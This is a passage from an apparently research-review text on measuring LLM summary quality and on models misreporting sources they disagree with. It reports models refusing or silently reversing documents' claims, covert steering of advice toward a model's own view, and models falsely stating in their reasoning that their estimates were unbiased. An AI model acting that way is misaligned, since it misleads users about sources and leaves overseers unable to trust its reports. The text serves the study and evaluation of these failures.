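This produced 370 summaries. One set of left-leaning articles makes three accusations against Florida governor Ron DeSantis: he has authoritarian tendencies, his election police force threatens democracy, and he restricts freedoms while calling Florida the freest state. A poor summary of these articles keeps the first and third accusations, but praises the election police for protecting democracy and adds advice to Donald Trump from the other side's articles. Its coverage is 2/3 and its faithfulness is 1/2.

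These errors are more obvious than many real ones. A model is more likely to overstate an argument, or present one columnist's view as that of the whole side, than to turn an accusation into praise. A measure that does well on this test could therefore do worse on real drafts.

### Which measures tracked the true scores

Ri and colleagues compared each measure with the true scores in two ways. Spearman correlation shows how well the measure's ordering of all the summaries matches the true ordering. Pairwise accuracy, which they call *winrate*, is how often the measure ranks the better of two summaries of the same articles higher, where guessing would give 0.5.

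| Measure | How it works | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | | | |
| LLM-Coverage | language model gives 1 to 5 | 0.707 | 0.739 |
| BERTScore, recall | matches words by their vectors | 0.527 | 0.815 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | matches word sequences | 0.473 | 0.780 |
| **Faithfulness** | | | |
| LLM-Faithfulness | language model gives 1 to 5 | 0.706 | 0.537 |
| AlignScore | model trained to check factual consistency | 0.650 | 0.773 |
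| MiniCheck | small fact-checking model | 0.578 | 0.747 |
| ROUGE-L, precision | matches word sequences | 0.333 | 0.714 |
| SummaC | model trained to detect contradictions | −0.016 | 0.315 |

They chose LLM-Coverage and AlignScore for their later experiments and concluded that the older word-matching measures underperform. For coverage, the older measures do have lower correlations, but BERTScore and ROUGE both beat LLM-Coverage on pairwise accuracy. One likely reason is that summaries with more points are usually longer in this test, so they share more words with the articles. Real one-sentence drafts differ less in length, which would make word matching less useful.

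SummaC did worse than guessing, but *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which tested 14 automatic measures on seven datasets, found that SummaC works well for standard accuracy checks. The failure may be specific to summaries that compress several opinion pieces into one sentence. It is a good reason to test a measure on the intended task before relying on it.

Deas and McKeown suspect that AlignScore is politically biased, a weakness the pairwise test can't reveal. In their example, two summaries about William Barr, then the US attorney general, have no noticeable errors, but AlignScore gave the right-leaning one 94.4 out of 100 and the left-leaning one 0.8. It also scored right-leaning summaries significantly higher for most models, including GPT-4o, whose summaries averaged 51.8 for the right and 41.0 for the left. AlignScore is therefore safer for comparing drafts about the same side than for deciding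 whether a model treats both sides equally well.

### Why a judge can correlate well and choose badly

LLM-Faithfulness has the highest correlation of the faithfulness measures in the table, but it picked the better of two summaries only 53.7% of the time. With a margin of error of about nine points, that is indistinguishable from guessing. A made-up example shows how both results can be true of the same judge:

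| Summary | True faithfulness | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A, first draft | 0.80 | 4 |
| Topic A, second draft | 0.75 | 4 |
| Topic B, first draft | 0.40 | 2 |
| Topic B, second draft | 0.33 | 2 |

The correlation over all four summaries is 0.89, but it comes entirely from the difference between topics, so the judge doesn't help choose between two drafts on the same topic. The same problem may affect the judges' agreement on the Cuban storylines.

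Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an LLM judge on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and 67% of pairs were tied. Choosing the answer with the top score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

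Ties probably explain much of the poor result for LLM-Faithfulness too. Ri and colleagues don't say how they counted ties, but Llama-3.3-70B, another model they tried as the judge, had a correlation of 0.735 and a pairwise accuracy of only 0.343. Such a high correlation is hard to reconcile with an accuracy so far below chance unless ties counted as errors. If they did, and a third of the pairs were tied, an accuracy of 0.537 would mean that the judge was right on about 80% of the pairs it didn't tie.

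Another problem is that the prompt mixes faithfulness with coverage. It defines faithfulness as the absence of factual errors, but a summary gets the top score only if it also includes all of the main arguments. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the "faithfulness" score correlated more strongly with true coverage (0.702) than with true faithfulness (0.616).

The exact figures are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the same judge, Mistral-7B, has a correlation of 0.646 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.498. The conclusion is the same with either pair.

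### Choosing among drafts

Ri and colleagues then compared six ways of writing the summaries, all with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. One of them, called *reranking*, ranks drafts of a summary rather than documents, and every draft is based on the same articles.

- **Plain prompting:** the model writes one summary.
- **Debate:** three copies of the model revise their summaries over three rounds after reading each other's.
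- **Self-revision:** the model criticises and rewrites its own summary three times.
- **Attention changes:** a method called PINE alters the model's internal processing so that it gives more weight to the requested side's articles.
- **Best of nine:** the model writes nine drafts, and Qwen2.5-14B selects one using the LLM-Coverage and LLM-Faithfulness prompts.
- **Preference training:** the same scoring sorts drafts into better and worse ones, and training makes the model more likely to write the better ones. The trained model also writes several drafts and keeps the best.

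Political science students compared the summaries with the articles. These are the average numbers of points per summary:

| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Self-revision | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Attention changes | 1.21 | 3.24 | 0.71 |
| Best of nine | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
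| Preference training | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Human scores for coverage rose from 0.347 with plain prompting to 0.410 with the best of nine and 0.437 with preference training. Faithfulness scores rose from 0.642 to 0.673 and 0.724, respectively. The same two methods also scored highest on the automatic measures. Preference training gained 0.59 points on LLM-Coverage's five-point scale and 0.081 on AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1. Debate, self-revision and attention changes made little difference on these measures.

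Most of the gain in faithfulness from choosing among nine drafts came from including more true points, not from removing false ones. The average number of unsupported points fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. If it had stayed at 0.77, the extra true points would still have produced about four fifths of the gain. For preference training, the same calculation gives a little over half. This fits the pairwise tests, in which Qwen2.5-14B picked the summary with better coverage 75% of the time but the more faithful one only 52% of the time.

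Selecting drafts with AlignScore might remove more false points, since its pairwise accuracy for faithfulness was 77%. Ri and colleagues used AlignScore to grade the finished summaries, so also selecting drafts with it would have biased the comparison. Someone who only wants a good summary could still use it to select drafts.

Some of the differences could be noise, because each method has only 75 human annotations. Preference training's increase in included points is about 2.6 standard errors, but its drop in unsupported points is only about one standard error. The same students rated all six summaries in a set side by side, so a paired analysis might give a clearer answer. Identifying key points is also a matter of judgement. When two annotators marked the same articles, about 67% of their highlights overlapped, compared with 24% for random highlighting.

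Even with more computation, the prompting methods did not match the trained model overall. Debate with nine copies of the model and at least four rounds scored slightly higher on coverage than the trained model when the trained model wrote only three drafts, but not when it wrote 18. Debate scored lower on faithfulness in every setting. Self-revision improved coverage over as many as 18 rounds but did not improve faithfulness. Replacing the language-model scores with ROUGE made both draft selection and preference training worse, even though ROUGE had good pairwise accuracy on the test summaries.

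Even the best method left out more than half of the key points, partly because a single sentence has little room for four or five arguments. The unsupported points are harder to excuse, and they made up more than a quarter of what the best summaries attributed to a side. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than current models, so these rates are a poor guide to what a user would get today. The comparison between methods is more likely to hold for newer models, though selection may help less if those models make fewer errors.

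### Whether the measures have changed since

Researchers publishing in 2026 have not settled on a replacement for these measures. Huang and colleagues still use ROUGE, BERTScore and AlignScore to check the quality of their news summaries, and add separate measures of political balance. They also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries. This improved one measure of balance for Llama, made Gemma worse on most measures and hardly affected Qwen.

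Other papers have a language model judge the summary as a whole. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has Qwen-3-32B rate political summaries from 1 to 5 on coverage, factual alignment, coherence and neutrality, and leaves an expert human evaluation to future work. Whole-number scores like these can produce ties, as with LLM-Faithfulness. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), a model summarises a news item from a target perspective, and Gemini 3 Pro labels the result as left, center or right without seeing the original. This labelling tests controllability but not faithfulness, because a summary full of invented left-wing arguments would still get the label "left".

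The judges have improved. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five newer judges ranked summaries from six systems and agreed with the human majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs. Ranking summaries side by side also avoids most ties. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), judges check one sentence at a time, and Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on only 10% to 14% of sentences. Neither result covers summaries of one side of a dispute, where a judge must also notice when a true statement belongs to the other side.

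The benchmark by Kim and Kim is the closest successor to the formulas of Ri and colleagues, and it also tests written answers to requests for one kind of explanation. For each known line of explanation, a judge decides whether the answer contains it. *Recall*, which is similar to coverage, is the share of requested explanations that the answer includes. *Precision*, which is similar to faithfulness, is the share of included explanations that the user requested. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82.7% of these decisions.

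When GPT-5 received only facts that supported the requested perspective, its recall was 79% but its precision was only 49%. An answer that included every known explanation would have a precision of about 41%. Telling GPT-5 to leave out other perspectives raised its precision to just 52%. The unwanted explanations were true, so an ordinary fact check might not flag them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also received documents from other perspectives, its precision fell from 48% to 39%, while its score on a standard faithfulness measure rose from 64% to 70%. These perspectives are academic, but a political summary could fail in the same way.

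Counting points also gives every omission the same weight, even one that reverses the apparent balance of a debate. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) maps which arguments support or attack each proposal, in both the debate and its summary. Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument with 0.2. If one argument supports a proposal and two attack it, the attacks combine to $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.36$, and the proposal's strength falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.36 - 0.2) = 0.42$. If the summary leaves out both attacks, the strength rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.60$, so a proposal that met net opposition in the debate appears to have net support.

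This method depends on classifying the arguments correctly, which is hard even for people. Annotators with expertise in European politics labelled whether one argument in a pair supported the other, attacked it or did neither, and they agreed on 76.6% of pairs. The best model matched their final labels 74% of the time.

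## Reporting sources the model disagrees with

The errors in the political summaries were mostly omissions. A summary can also be wrong because the document's claim conflicts with what the model learned in training. For example, a historian might ask for pamphlets that argued against a vaccine. The system might find one but describe it as a defense of the vaccine's safety, and the historian may then discard a source they were looking for.

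Zahraei and colleagues used a dataset called FaithConflict to measure how often this happens. Here, a model "disagrees" with a document if the document's claim conflicts with the answer the model would give without seeing the document.

### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

FaithConflict has 940 pairs of made-up documents, which average 264 words each. The two documents in a pair use identical words to describe a large study by several institutions, except for the study's conclusion. In one pair, the study concludes in one document that infants should sleep on their backs, and in the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The document that fits accepted knowledge is the *confirming* version, and the other is the *opposing* version. The model has to summarise each document in one sentence.

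The gap is the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries:

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{opposing}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the confirming documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 points. It failed on about 9 of the 940 confirming documents and about 313 of the opposing ones. Difficult prose can't explain the difference, because the wording is the same in both sets.

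A language model sorted the summaries into eight types. The made-up summaries below show what each type would look like for the document about stomach sleeping.

| Type | Summary | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Separate note | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
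| Inserted label | A study falsely claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Added correction | A study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. However, infants are safer on their backs. | No |
| Recasting | This appears to be a hypothetical study of infant sleep. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent reversal | A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

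Silent reversal is the worst of these for readers, because they end up believing the opposite of what the document says and have no reason to check. GPT-4o did this when summarizing a study that supposedly showed psychological damage to children of same-sex parents. It wrote that the study had found "no evidence" of such harm.

Other distinctions in the table are much finer. A separate note and an added correction give the reader nearly the same information, but only the note counts as faithful. Hedging weakens a claim, but models can also make the opposite error and strengthen it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), texts that models rewrote several times tended to end up more certain than the originals.

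The judge's faithful and unfaithful labels matched the majority vote of five people on all 100 sampled summaries. A bigger concern is that every model got the same pairs, and the paper describes no check that each model rejects the opposing claims. A small model that can't calculate a determinant will copy a wrong one, which makes it look more faithful than a model that can.

### Size and preference training

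Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 model versions from eight families, and all had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, had the largest gap. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and the other open models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers queried the commercial services in May 2026 but did not record exact versions. All of these models are behind today's best, and a follow-up got no usable output from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

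Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have public checkpoints from several stages of training, so one can follow the gap as it grows. After training on example answers, the models go through preference training with a method called DPO, then a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

| Model | Gap after training on example answers | Gap after preference training | Gap in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
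| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during preference training in all four models. In all five families with two sizes, the larger final version had the larger gap. In Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. Before preference training, however, the larger Tulu had the smaller gap, so size alone doesn't produce the effect. Size also doesn't reliably predict the gap across families. DeepSeek-V3 has several times as many parameters as the largest Tulu, but its gap was only 15.8 points.

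Preference training also changed how Tulu failed. On documents containing stereotypes or health and science misinformation, silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of the 70-billion-parameter model's summaries. Hedging, which a reader could notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost the same overall gap as this Tulu model but behaved differently. It refused 46.6% of the opposing safety documents and silently reversed 1.3%. Over all opposing documents, refusals make up more than half of its failures. The paper's stated subject is silent alteration, which fits Tulu much better than Claude. When choosing a model to summarise disputed sources, the types of failure matter as well as the gap, because a user can respond to a refusal by opening the document.

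Zahraei and colleagues call the effect "alignment-induced" and name safety training as a primary cause of it on safety documents, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety-related examples. Removing the examples reduced the gap on safety documents by less than a fifth, from 40.4 to 32.9 points, and the gap on factual and mathematical documents, which carry no safety risk, rose from 20.8 to 25.0. Some safety examples probably got past the filter, but much of the effect seems to come from training a model to give correct answers, which carries over to tasks where the user asked only what a document says.

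### Step-by-step reasoning

Another version of the test added an instruction to think step by step about what the document claims before summarising it. The gap widened for 17 of the 22 models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Claude's rate of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming ones. Because both rates fell by similar amounts, the gap between them hardly changed, at 32.1 points. In about 65% of the opposing cases with readable reasoning, the reasoning contained an argument that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy, and the summary that followed often described the document as a fabrication.

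Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect on real documents. The researchers had seven models summarise 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and reasoning lowered the failure rate for all seven, from 40.9% to 30.5% on average. Only 2 of the 4,592 summaries silently reversed a post's claim. Most failures under the direct prompt were hedges such as "the poster claims that", which is arguably an accurate way to report a forum post, so the failure rates are probably too high. The posts also have no confirming versions to compare against, so it is unclear how much of the hedging comes from disagreement.

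Reasoning before ranking improved the Cuban storylines, but it may not improve the summaries written from them, so ranking and summarizing need separate tests.

### Political opinions

The most relevant result for steering by agenda concerns the 306 pairs on subjective questions. A third of these pairs are on political questions, such as whether immigration lowers the wages of native-born workers. The rest are on historical and moral judgements or open scientific questions.

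Under the direct prompt, every model reported at least 86.6% of the opposing documents in this group faithfully. An early version of Tulu had the lowest figure, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all exceeded 97%. Those runs used a one-line system prompt, and without it the lowest figure was 84.0%. The gap averaged −0.4 points, so the models reported both sides about equally well. A political agenda alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model misreport the documents that support it.

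Three models fell well below this level under the reasoning prompt. Two early versions of Tulu 8B faithfully reported 77% and 80% of the opposing documents, and Claude faithfully reported only 30.7%. Claude's rate for the confirming documents was similar, at 32.4%, which suggests general suspicion of the documents rather than a preference for one political side.

The results under the direct prompt are plausibly good because a model with no firm answer to a question has nothing to correct. Scores from the Tulu 3 reward model, which rates answers during training, are consistent with this explanation. It scored the faithful report higher in 98.5% of political pairs but in only 50.0% of pairs about health misinformation. The researchers wrote these reports from fixed templates, and a second comparison using real model outputs gave a less clear result on the safety documents.

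The models did much worse on factual claims and claims about groups of people, which many political arguments also rest on. Claude faithfully summarized only 25.2% of the opposing documents about social groups, and GPT-4o 58.9%. Someone studying propaganda against a religious minority would need faithful summaries of such documents. The test is also simpler than most real uses, because each summary covers one document with one claim, and even the political opinions are presented as the findings of a study. The models might treat a columnist's argument on the same question differently.

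### Whether a model should repeat a dangerous falsehood

One could object that many of these "failures" are good behaviour. A parent who reads that a large study confirmed the safety of stomach sleeping might act on it. The studies also don't exist, so Claude was right when it called a document fabricated, and a careful human assistant might well have said the same.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that the right behaviour depends on the request. A model asked whether stomach sleeping is safe should answer the question and correct the falsehood, but a model asked what a document claims should report the claim. It can add a clearly separate warning without being marked down. They count only refusals and changes that the model hides or blends into the summary as failures.

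This reply seems right for silent reversals, which can do harm even by the objector's own standard. A moderator who uses a model to find posts promoting stomach sleeping would miss any that the model rewrote as good advice. The reply is less convincing for refusals and added corrections. A refusal is unhelpful but doesn't misrepresent the source, and a correction that begins with "However" is about as clearly marked as a note in brackets.

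Models also make the opposite mistake of following a wrong document when the user wants the correct answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that argued for wrong answers to advanced questions about psychology, economics and health. They used only the 86 questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. In a multiple-choice test that also included two older datasets, the models usually gave the document's wrong answer on all but one dataset, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

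The conflict appeared in the reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models substantially more often than in their answers to the user. On more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did.

Luo and colleagues want models to correct a false source, and Zahraei and colleagues want them to report what it says. The separate note satisfies both, because the reader learns what the document claims and that the model has reason to doubt it.

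### Attempts to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of its own. Zahraei and colleagues tried this with 15 of the models. For GPT-4o, faithful summaries of opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, which shrank its gap from 20.5 to about 4 points. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 83.2% to 97.0%. The paper concludes that prompting does not solve the problem, although it nearly did for these two models. Claude improved only from 66.7% to 75.5%.

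Four models got worse with the instruction. Without it, Gemma 3 12B often reported a stereotype and then disputed it in a separate note. The instruction forbade such notes, and the model's rate of faithful summaries on documents about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An instruction that explicitly allows a separate note would probably avoid this drop, but the researchers didn't try one.

Retraining also had a large effect. When the researchers repeated Tulu 8B's preference training with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer faithfully summarized an opposing document, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the model became less safe or less capable.

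They also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations while it was writing, a technique called activation steering, which is unrelated to steering by agenda. The activations differed between opposing and confirming documents mostly along one direction, with words like "according to" towards one end and words like "despite" and "unfortunately" towards the other. Pushing the activations along a similar direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76.0% to 93.0% on 100 test cases, but the benefit collapsed when the push was about twice as strong as the best one. They didn't report the effect on the gap. The method works only for someone who runs the model on their own machines.

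### When two documents contradict each other

A search on a disputed subject will often return documents that contradict each other. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) gives models such documents, for example one that dates the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another that dates it to 1989. Although the prompt told the model to mention any conflict between the documents, Qwen3.5-0.8B answered "1989" without mentioning the disagreement.

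The model mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 answers. The true rate is probably nearer 40%, because 181 of the answers broke off early and were counted as failures. The model has only 0.8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest Tulu, so its rate may not be typical of larger models.

While the model was writing its answer, its activations showed almost perfectly which document it was following. Pushing them one way raised the share of answers taken from the second document from about 52% to 75%, and the other way lowered it to 32%. Whether the model would mention the conflict depended on a different, weaker signal in later layers.

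Assefa and Cho then tested interventions on 109 questions where the model had not mentioned the conflict despite the instruction and seemed unable to answer without the documents. The best intervention made the model mention the conflict in 46 answers, while 56 remained one-sided. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, showed similar signals, but Assefa and Cho didn't establish that the disclosure intervention works on it.

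### Advice that favours the model's own side

A user may ask for advice as well as a summary. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models 220 questions with no agreed answer. They made each model choose a side, then asked the same question in fresh conversations. The request most like an agenda was for the best argument for a stated side. Given that request, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength and showed almost no sign of the side they had chosen.

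The models behaved very differently when a user mentioned leaning towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where positive numbers favour the side that the model had chosen. If $s_w$ is the score when the user leans with the model and $s_a$ the score when the user leans against it, then

$$\text{own influence} = \frac{s_w + s_a}{2}, \qquad \text{user influence} = \frac{s_w - s_a}{2}$$

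The last two columns of this table recover the average scores by adding and subtracting the two influences, for the 50 questions about public policy:

| Model | Own influence | User influence | User leans with model | User leans against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 |
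| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly echoed the user's view. Claude and Muse gave no verdict in almost nine out of ten replies. Grok supported users who shared its position and, on average, gave no support to those who didn't. Across all six models, replies favored the model's own position more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on policy.

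Across all the subjects, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model and 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, which is a slightly unfair description of some replies. For example, Grok opened every reply about cancelling student debt with "No", which a user can hardly miss, even though Grok didn't present it as an opinion. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, far more than any other model.

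*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar influence on numerical estimates, which a model's values shouldn't affect. Claude models wrote in their reasoning that their estimates were unbiased when they were not, while Qwen models explained how their values had affected the answer.

The same thing may happen after a search, but this is an inference, because the conversations about contested questions didn't involve any documents. If it does, a user who asks for a summary of five articles and then for advice could get an accurate summary followed by advice that favours the model's side. Checking the summary against the articles wouldn't reveal this bias, but asking for the best case for each side in separate conversations might, because the user could then see which arguments the advice had left out.
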